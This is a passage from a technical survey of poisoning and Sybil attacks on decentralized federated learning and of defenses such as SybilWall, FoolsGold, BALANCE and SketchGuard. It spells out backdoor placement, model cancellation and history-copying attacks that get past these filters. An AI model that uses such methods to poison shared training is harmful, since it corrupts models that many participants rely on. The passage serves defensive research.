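If the attacker poisons its model once and then averages like everyone else, after three rounds its neighbors each have a value of 0.22, the nodes two steps away each have 0.11, and the node on the far side has 0.07. The six values still add up to 1. Averaging spreads the poison without removing any of it, so every node ends up with one sixth.

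A more determined attacker ignores its neighbors and sends 1 in every round:

| Round | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The poison is weaker further from the attacker, but all five honest nodes eventually reach 1 because nothing pulls them back toward 0. Distance only delays this. The gap between the honest nodes' values and the attacker's halves about every seven rounds in the ring of six, while in a ring of 100 it eventually takes about 2,100 rounds to halve.

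Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that a "natural dampening effect" protects a network with few attack edges. They attribute it to the repeated cycle of training and averaging, so the ring needs training too. Suppose honest training removes a fixed share of the poison after each averaging step. The values then settle at these levels:

| Poison removed per round | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
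|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The assumption is therefore reasonable for poison that honest training quickly corrects, such as flipped labels in a network where many nodes hold examples of the affected classes. It is less reasonable for backdoors, which honest training does little to reverse.

The ring is a simplification because an attack score need not rise in proportion to a parameter. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) trained real models on a ring with one backdoor attacker and found that the backdoor survived only a limited number of steps from the attacker. Training on honest nodes may have partly removed the backdoor, or training may have ended before it could spread further.

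### Choosing which nodes to corrupt

Gabrielli and Tolomei ask which nodes an attacker should corrupt if it can afford only a few. Testing every combination by training would take far too long, so they calculate a score, Byzantine Placement Influence, from the network alone:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik}$$

$H$ is the set of honest nodes, $B$ is the set of attackers, and $W$ is the table of averaging weights. The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the share of node $k$'s model that reaches node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. The score is the sum of these shares over $T$ rounds, divided by the number of honest nodes.

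For the attacker on the ring of six, the score is 0.13 after one round and about 4.9 after 30. It keeps growing because it is calculated as if the attacker adds a new push to its model every round, and each push eventually leaves one sixth of its size at every node. The score does not include the effects of training.

To choose the attackers, the method adds one node at a time, always the one that raises the score most. It then swaps nodes in and out for as long as this helps. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the method on networks of 50 nodes, five of them attackers, that trained on evenly distributed MNIST digits for 30 rounds. The nodes had four or five connections on average. The attackers put a white square on a fifth of their images and labeled them 0. The table gives the average backdoor success rate among honest nodes:

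| Network | Random nodes | Most connected nodes | Nodes far apart | Highest influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of small groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Densely linked groups (Dragonfly) | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few large hubs) | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Core and periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
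| Random geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Corrupting the most connected nodes works well in networks where some nodes are much better connected than others, but in the other networks it works no better than corrupting nodes at random. These results are averages over five runs, and some varied widely between runs.

The last row is relevant to SybilWall, because Werthenbach and Pouwelse also used random geometric networks and spread the attack edges apart. This placement may not be the most effective way to spread poison, so their results at low densities, where the attacker reaches only some nodes, may be too favorable to the defense.

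Position can also change how good a defense looks. BALANCE, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), accepts a neighbor's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated its evaluation with 20 nodes and four attackers, once with the original attackers and once with those their own method chose:

| Network | Backdoor success, original attackers | Backdoor success, chosen attackers |
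|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

In some cases, the backdoor worked better under BALANCE than under plain averaging. The threshold in this test was loose enough that, at the end of training, a node still accepted models that differed from its own by up to 91% of its own model's length. A backdoor may need a far smaller change. Position also mattered in a longer, 300-round test of BALANCE with an untargeted attack. The chosen attackers caused a growing loss of accuracy, while the original ones did limited damage.

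### Hubs, time and the number of attackers

The comparison of six networks covered only 30 rounds. An attacker's position seems to matter less for a backdoor when training runs longer with plain averaging. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) placed three attackers in a network of 60 nodes. Each attacker poisoned half its data and multiplied its updates by ten. While the models' accuracy was in the low 90s, well-connected attackers succeeded about twice as often as randomly chosen ones. Once accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor was highly successful wherever the attackers were. In the ring, too, distance delays a persistent attacker but doesn't stop it.

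Attackers didn't need to see the whole network either. Their final success rate was 98% when they could choose only from the 20% of nodes they could see, compared with 99% when they could see every node.

Syros and colleagues found that scale-free networks were the most vulnerable and attributed this to hubs. However, density could explain some of the difference, because nodes in their scale-free network averaged 19 connections, compared with 12 in the small-world network (mostly local links with some long-range ones) and fewer than six in the random one.

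Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence on hubs in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*. They compared random attackers with the most connected ones in networks of 150 nodes, 45 of them malicious. In a network with a few large hubs, corrupting the hubs instead of random nodes raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 48 percentage points. In a small-world network, where most nodes have similar numbers of connections, the difference was one point.

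More attackers can make up for worse positions. In another test on the network with hubs, where nodes were online only 20% of the time, 40 randomly placed attackers did slightly more damage than 20 at the hubs. This matters for Sybil attacks because creating extra identities may be easier than gaining a hub position. However, the attackers in this test were offline as often as the other nodes, while a real attacker would probably stay online.

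SybilWall's limit on connections rules out large hubs. Other protocols, such as Elevator, create them on purpose, and coordinated attackers can take over Elevator's hubs. Legheraba and colleagues point out that HEAL, a federated learning system, uses these hubs to combine models, so attackers who captured them could poison the whole network.

A poisoned node does much less harm if it otherwise follows the rules. In *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) gave one or more of 50 nodes distorted images of one digit that resembled another. Plain averaging worked well when a single node held all the bad data, even if that node was the largest hub. The same amount of bad data did far more damage when it was spread across several nodes. The study covered poor data rather than deliberate attacks, but an attacker with several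 identities could spread its data in the same way.

Other methods slow the spread of poisoned updates. Pham and colleagues divided each model into parts and sent one part per message. With more than four parts and attackers at random positions, the backdoor's success rate stayed between 10% and 20% in every network except the one with hubs. Syros and colleagues limited neighbors' updates to a tenth of the size allowed for a node's own. In a test where 10% of nodes were attackers, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero with an accuracy of 96%, while the trimmed mean had no effect on the attack. However, the attackers had enlarged their updates tenfold, and size limits work best against enlarged updates.

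### What attackers learn from neighbors' models

A participant in federated learning sees only the combined model that the server sends back. In decentralized learning, it receives each neighbor's model separately. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, show how an attacker can use this to cancel honest contributions. To make node $i$ adopt a target model θ*, the attacker $b$ sends

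$$\theta_{b} = \frac{\theta^{*} - \sum_{j \in H} W_{ij}\,\theta_j}{W_{ib}}$$

where the sum covers node $i$ itself and its honest neighbors. Suppose these have the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and node $i$ weighs all four models equally. If the attacker wants the result to be 0, it sends −3. To calculate this, it has to know the other models before it sends its own, which it can do by connecting to all of the node's neighbors and answering last.

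Raynal and colleagues tested the attack on ClippedGossip with eight honest nodes and one attacker, using MNIST digits divided by class. The attacker's target was a model with every parameter at zero. Clipping slowed the attack, but within 150 rounds all honest nodes had the target model. Their accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing, compared with between 63% and 87% without the attack.

The attacker also used cancellation to isolate one node, canceling everything the victim received from others so that it learned only from its own data. The victim's accuracy fell to between 9% and 24%, and the other nodes' accuracy to between 35% and 62%.

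Both attacks require the attacker to send a different model to each victim. SybilWall rules this out by assuming that every node sends the same model to all its neighbors. An attacker could get around this by attaching a separate Sybil to each victim. Each Sybil would then have only one honest neighbor, so the victims could receive different models without any Sybil violating the assumption.

Such Sybils might not look alike either, because each would be canceling different models. In the earlier example, honest models had a similarity of 0.99. If each victim averages three honest models with one Sybil model, and the attacker's target is close to the honest models, the Sybil models would have a similarity of about 0.97. This calculation is idealized and covers a single round, and SybilWall's changing weights would make exact cancellation harder.

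### Copying an honest node

A Sybil that sees an honest node's history could also make that node look suspicious by signing a copy of the history as its own and sending it out. SybilWall's signatures don't prevent this, because they don't show who produced a history first.

The five updates from the FoolsGold example show the effect. Suppose node D has A, B, C and S1 as neighbors and receives S2's history by gossip. In the first case, S2 sends poison as before. In the second, it copies B:

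| Neighbor of D | Weight if S2 sends poison | Weight if S2 copies B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| S1 | 0 | 1 |

B now has a perfect match and loses all its weight. Pardoning doesn't help, because B and S2 have the same highest similarity. S1 no longer has a match, so it gets full weight. If D also gives its own model full weight, S1 supplies a quarter of D's next model.

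Gossip helps the attacker in two ways here. It can deliver the history of a distant honest node for a Sybil to copy, and it can carry the copy back to that node's neighbors, even if the Sybil has no attack edge to any of them.

An attacker that wants the model to classify 1s as 7s could choose its victims by testing the models it receives on images of 1s. It can then copy the nodes whose models recognize 1s best, because those nodes do the most to correct the attack.

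Requiring every node to commit to its history before seeing anyone else's would not help much. The Sybil could copy the previous round's history, and after 100 rounds, leaving the latest model out of the sum barely changes its direction. The attack needs one identity for each node it silences, so it would be harder in a network that limits identities. This argument is based on SybilWall's design, and an experiment would be needed to measure how well the attack works.

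### Can decentralized learning match a server?

Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralized learning can't be more robust than federated learning. A server receives every update, so it can apply any aggregation rule a node could and has more information to apply it to. It also sends everyone the same model, which prevents an attacker from targeting one participant. A fully connected network comes closest to matching this robustness, but the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes.

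They add that an attacker has more influence in a sparse network. With a server and 100 participants, each participant supplies 1% of the average, but a node with eight neighbors gives each of them 11%. The attacker does have more influence on its neighbors, but it reaches fewer nodes directly. For Sybils, the two effects can cancel out. If 13 Sybils join 99 honest nodes, they supply 11.6% of a server's plain average. If each honest node instead has eight neighbors, one of them a Sybil, the Sybils supply 11.1% of each honest node's average.

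The server can defend itself better than a node can because it has all 13 Sybils' updates to compare, whereas each node has only one.

In tests with nine participants, one of them malicious, a fully connected network did worse than a central server under plain averaging. With clipping or another robust rule, the two were almost equally accurate, while a ring network still failed. So when every node saw all the updates and used a robust rule, the attacker gained little from being able to send different models to different nodes. The attacker simply returned slightly noisy copies of honest models, so a stronger attack might make the fully connected network do worse than the server again.

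The argument also depends on the server being honest. A dishonest server could send every participant any model it chose, without having to get past an aggregation rule. A server that fails to filter out a poisoned update passes it to everyone in a single round, as Gabrielli and Tolomei point out, whereas in a sparse network the update takes time to spread. Nodes can also check their neighbors' models against their own private data, as in Sentinel, while a server usually has no such data.

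Sabella and colleagues found that federated learning withstood bad data better than decentralized learning in the long run, which supports Raynal and colleagues. All these experiments used methods in which nodes train separately and then average the results. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that the important difference is between such methods and those in which nodes jointly solve one optimization problem. They expect this difference to affect robustness, but call the joint approach under-explored.

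### When wider gossip favors each side

The longer gossip takes to deliver evidence of an attack, the more the attacker can influence honest nodes. In the earlier SybilWall example, a node waited 20 rounds on average for a matching history when Sybils were rare, and three or four when they were common. Suppose both neighbors of the attacker on the ring of six stop using its values after four rounds. Averaging then leaves the honest nodes with a value of about one third, compared with about 0.85 if the neighbors stop after 20 rounds. Honest training can later undo the effect of flipped labels, but a backdoor may remain long after the attacker has lost its influence.

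Sharing histories more widely through gossip helps honest nodes most when many similar Sybils try to cause an error that honest training can correct. It helps least when a few identities plant a backdoor, because few histories match and the damage lasts. Wider gossip may even favor the attacker if identities can be created freely and Sybils can copy histories.

Whether exchanging models more widely helps honest nodes more than attackers depends on who gets the new connections. Raynal and colleagues found that honest nodes' models stayed closer together under attack when the nodes had more neighbors, but they added connections only between honest nodes and kept the attacker's number of connections fixed. The limit that Gaucher and colleagues proved likewise rises with connections among honest nodes and falls with the number of Byzantine neighbors. In an open network, a node can't tell which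 newcomers are honest, so some of its new connections may be attack edges. Requesting models at random stops an attacker from choosing its position, but how often honest nodes receive its models then depends on its share of identities.

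## What the defenses cost in accuracy, computation and traffic

Wider gossip gives a node more to compare, but the network has to transmit and store all of it. The extra traffic and storage hardly matter for the small models used in most experiments. For a model with a billion parameters, traffic becomes the main obstacle, while the comparisons still take little computation. The defenses can also reduce honest nodes' accuracy, even when nobody attacks.

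### Computation

FoolsGold compares every pair of nodes, so $n$ nodes require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is 1,225 comparisons for 50 nodes and 499,500 for 1,000 nodes, about 400 times as many. Fung and colleagues ran FoolsGold with 10 to 50 nodes, and it never took more than 1.5 seconds. The slowdown was negligible when the nodes trained a deep network on a graphics processor, because the training took so long. At the same speed per comparison, 1,000 nodes could take up to ten minutes per round, although the prototype was not optimized and faster ways of comparing angles exist.

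For deep networks, FoolsGold reduces computation by comparing only the output layer of clients' updates. In the larger face-recognition network, that layer has about 41,000 of the 128 million parameters. The saving is smaller for a language model, whose output layer has a set of weights for every token (a word or part of a word) the model can produce. With 50,000 tokens and 2,000 weights for each, the output layer has 100 million parameters.

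Werthenbach and Pouwelse timed the comparison on whole LeNet-5 models. The time grew with the square of the number of nodes, and the test used all the memory they had allocated. They see this as a reason to do without a server, because each node then compares only the 28 pairs among its eight neighbors, however large the network is.

But a SybilWall node also compares the histories it has stored. A node that keeps 100 histories compares 4,950 pairs, as many as a server with 100 participants, and all the nodes do this work. SybilWall therefore avoids quadratic growth only if nodes limit how many histories they keep.

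Even 4,950 comparisons take little computation compared with training. Each comparison takes about two operations per parameter, so together they take about 9,900 operations per parameter. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Comparing 100 histories therefore takes about as much computation as training on 1,650 tokens, or a few pages of text.

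An attacker can waste far more computation by prolonging training. Many systems stop training when the updates become small or the error on test data stops falling. Fung and colleagues describe a "training inflation" attack on these stopping rules, in which five Sybils joined ten honest nodes and kept the model from settling. The Sybils could also stop the disturbance whenever they chose, to avoid notice. Multi-Krum prevented the attack when it was set to tolerate more attackers than there were Sybils, but not when it was set to tolerate only two.

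Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that nodes stop training once accuracy levels off, before a backdoor takes full effect. Sybils can weaken this defense by delaying the leveling-off, which gives the backdoor more time.

### Traffic and memory

A SybilWall message contains two histories, each as long as the model. For LeNet-5, with about 60,000 parameters, a node with eight neighbors sends less than 4 MB per round. The same calculation for a model with one billion 32-bit parameters gives very different results:

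- One history takes up 4 GB, since each parameter needs four bytes.
- A message with two histories takes up 8 GB.
- A node with eight neighbors sends 64 GB per round and receives as much.
- A node that stores 100 histories needs 400 GB.

At an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, sending 64 GB takes about 85 minutes. Uploads would take almost 18 days for the 300 rounds of the label-flipping experiments and about 86 days for the 1,450 rounds of the backdoor experiments, not counting training time.

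Storing each number in 16 bits would halve the traffic, but it could corrupt the models. Nodes recover a neighbor's latest model by subtracting one history from another, and the numbers in these histories grow with every round. A standard 16-bit format rounds both 1,200.1 and 1,200.4 to 1,200, so late in training a parameter with the value 0.3 could come out as 0.

The following table compares defenses for 100 nodes and the same billion-parameter model. It assumes that nodes exchange whole models without compression.

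| Method | Received per node and round | Received in the whole network | Growth of total traffic with $n$ nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold on a server | 4 GB (server: 400 GB) | 0.8 TB | $n$ |
| Plain averaging, 8 neighbors | 32 GB | 3.2 TB | $n$ |
| SybilWall, 8 neighbors | 64 GB | 6.4 TB | $n$ |
| RPEL, 15 requests | 60 GB | 6.0 TB | $n \log n$ |
| Every node to every other | 396 GB | 39.6 TB | $n^2$ |

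Removing the server reduces the load on the busiest machine but increases total traffic. SybilWall moves eight times as much data as FoolsGold does with a server, and half of SybilWall's traffic is gossip.

SybilWall's traffic per node doesn't grow with the network, but the time it takes to collect evidence does. A node receives at most eight forwarded histories per round. Even if none were duplicates, the node would need 12 rounds to collect the history of every node in a network of 100, and 1,249 rounds in a network of 10,000.

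RPEL's traffic per node grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a network of 100,000 nodes, 20% of them attackers, 341 requests per node per round are enough, according to the proof. With the billion-parameter model, that is about 1.4 TB per node, compared with 400 TB if every node contacts every other. For defenses on fixed networks, where attackers may choose their positions, El Mrini and colleagues calculate that every honest node would need at least 20,001 neighbors to withstand 10,000 attackers, which would mean 80 TB per round.

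Nodes can also save traffic by training longer between exchanges. In another CIFAR-10 test, El Mrini and colleagues had each node take three training steps per round instead of one. Accuracy passed 75% much sooner, and six requests per round still worked about as well as contacting all 19 other nodes.

### Comparing compressed models

*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) proposes SketchGuard, which lets a node reject a neighbor's model without downloading it. The node compares short summaries first and downloads only the models whose summaries pass. In the paper's example, a node with 299 neighbors and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 GB per round under existing distance filters before it can reject anything.

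The summary is a Count Sketch. A random rule assigns each parameter to one of $k$ buckets and gives it a plus or minus sign, and each bucket holds the sum of its signed parameters:

$$s_b = \sum_{r:\,h(r)=b} \sigma(r)\, w_r$$

Here $w_r$ is parameter $r$, $h(r)$ is its bucket and $\sigma(r)$ is its sign. Suppose a model has the parameters (3, 1, 2, 5). The first and third go into one bucket, with a plus and a minus sign respectively, and the other two go into a second bucket, both with plus signs. The sketch is then (3 − 2, 1 + 5) = (1, 6). If the rule that assigns buckets and signs is random, the distance between two sketches is usually close to the distance between the models.

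An attacker who knows the rule in advance can exploit it. The model (103, 1, 102, 5) also has the sketch (1, 6), although it is very far from the original. SketchGuard prevents this with the following procedure:

1. Each node sends its neighbors a cryptographic hash of its trained model, so it can't change the model later.
2. Only then does the network draw the random rule for this round.
3. Nodes exchange sketches and reject neighbors whose sketches are too far from their own.
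4. Each node downloads the remaining models in full and applies the original distance test to them.
5. It permanently bans any neighbor whose model doesn't match the hash or the sketch it sent.

Because of the fourth step, a misleading sketch can cause an unnecessary download but can't get a model past the original filter. A sketch of 400 numbers is about 0.05% of the size of a model with 833,967 parameters.

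The traffic saved depends on how many neighbors a node rejects. Not counting the traffic from the sketches, a node that rejects three of ten neighbors saves 30%. SketchGuard assumes that most of each node's neighbors are honest, so it can't save more than about half. It saves almost nothing when there is no attack. In tests under attack, SketchGuard moved 70% as much data as a full exchange and took 61% as long per round as BALANCE, the distance filter it was built on. The extra computation took less than 1.7% of a round, and test error stayed within 0.003 of the uncompressed filter's.

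Rangwala and colleagues designed SketchGuard for distance filters, but sketches might save more in SybilWall, where nodes use forwarded histories only for comparison. Forwarding sketches would cut traffic in the billion-parameter example from 64 GB to about 32 GB per round. Each node would store eight full histories (32 GB) instead of 100.

By the usual error formula, a sketch of 400 numbers estimates a squared distance to within about 7%. If nodes scaled all histories to the same length first, this would be accurate enough to tell a similarity of 0.98 from one of 0.999. False sketches are a harder problem, because a node several steps away never downloads the model. It would have to rely on the sender's direct neighbors to check the sketch, and those could be Sybils too.

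### How both kinds of rule silence honest nodes

Similarity rules can reject honest nodes whose data is too much alike, and distance rules can reject honest nodes whose data is unusual. Suppose five honest hospitals train together without an attacker. A and B serve the same part of a city, and their updates have a similarity of 0.9. Every other pair has a similarity of 0.1, and all updates have length 1. FoolsGold and Krum, with a limit of one attacker, treat them as follows:

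| Hospital | FoolsGold weight | Krum score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 2.0 |
| C, D and E | 1 | 3.6 |

FoolsGold discards A and B, even with pardoning, because they look like Sybils, so the model learns nothing about diseases that only those two hospitals treat. Krum keeps the update from A or B and discards the other four, so the model learns nothing about diseases that only C, D or E treat.

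A median can lose rare data even without rejecting any node. If one of five nodes has examples of a certain class, it may send 1 for a parameter that helps recognize the class while the others send 0. The average is 0.2, which preserves some of the information, but the median is 0.

When Awan and colleagues compared FoolsGold with CONTRA, FoolsGold lost accuracy, which they attributed to its wrongly penalizing honest nodes. In experiments by Fung and colleagues, Multi-Krum removed honest updates when each node held data from a different class, even though they configured it with the exact number of Sybils.

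### Combining the rules

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold and Multi-Krum on MNIST against five Sybils that flipped labels and, at the same time, a lone attacker that sent an update pointing straight at its goal. FoolsGold by itself missed the lone attacker, and Multi-Krum by itself did not stop the Sybils. Used together, the two defenses stopped both attacks and did not interfere with each other.

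Multi-Krum was set to expect one attacker, so it removed only one update per round. A higher limit would have removed more honest updates. Even a limit of one loses an honest update when there is no lone attacker, because Multi-Krum still removes the update farthest from the rest. In the hospital example, FoolsGold has already discarded A and B, so Multi-Krum would remove C, D or E and leave only two of the five honest updates.

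Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried three additions to SybilWall on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers:

| Addition | How it works | Attack score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weighted average | Highest | Highest |
| Krum filter | Sets one model's weight to zero based on its Krum score | Substantially lower | About the same as without it |
| Median | Takes the median of the half of the models with the highest SybilWall weights | About as low as with the weighted median | Between the Krum filter and the weighted median |
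| Weighted median | Uses SybilWall's weights in a median of all models | Lowest | Considerably lower |

They consider the median the most promising of the three. They also conclude that every addition reduces accuracy somewhat, although the loss with the Krum filter was evidently small. They describe that filter as removing the model with the lowest Krum score, which is normally the one Krum would keep, so they may have meant the highest score.

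The accuracy loss with the two medians fits the rare-class example. The data was very uneven (α = 0.1), and a node had at most nine models to combine, including its own. After SybilWall dropped the lower half, the plain median covered only four or five models, so a class that one or two neighbors had learned could easily disappear. The results come from one dataset and appear only as curves, so they support a ranking but not an estimate of how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in security.

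### The largest tests so far

The table shows the largest tests with actual training that the developers of four defenses ran. The parameter count for RPEL follows from the layer sizes that El Mrini and colleagues list.

| Defense | Most participants | Largest model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 1,000, including 990 Sybils | 128 million parameters | Images, product reviews, network traffic |
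| SybilWall | 99 honest nodes plus Sybils | About 60,000 parameters | Images |
| RPEL | 100 | About 2.4 million parameters | Images |
| Gauntlet | About 24 per round | 72 billion parameters | Text |

FoolsGold and RPEL were each tested on their largest network and their largest model separately. In FoolsGold's tests, the 990 Sybils attacked a one-layer digit classifier with fewer than 8,000 parameters, and the test of the 128-million-parameter model had ten honest nodes. The test of RPEL's largest model, which recognized handwritten letters and digits, had 30 nodes, three of them attackers.

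Gauntlet was used to train Covenant-72B, a model more than 500 times as large as any other in the table, but this was a working project rather than a controlled test with known attackers. Unlike the other three defenses, Gauntlet also needed trusted data to score updates.

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 used data other than images. Tertulino and colleagues used hospital records, with a model of only 4,225 parameters, and Mosqueda González and colleagues used text messages. Rangwala and colleagues tested a language model as well as three image datasets. Their attacks either disrupted training in general or targeted the sketches, so these results don't show whether the filter stops a backdoor.

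The figures for much larger networks, such as RPEL's 100,000 nodes, come from simulations of peer sampling without training. El Mrini and colleagues considered training at that scale too resource-intensive.

Testing SybilWall on a model with 100 million parameters would be more practical. Each node would send 6.4 GB per round, which is slow over a home connection but manageable inside a computing cluster. The test could show whether Sybils' histories remain distinguishable from those of honest nodes in a model more than 1,000 times the size of LeNet-5.
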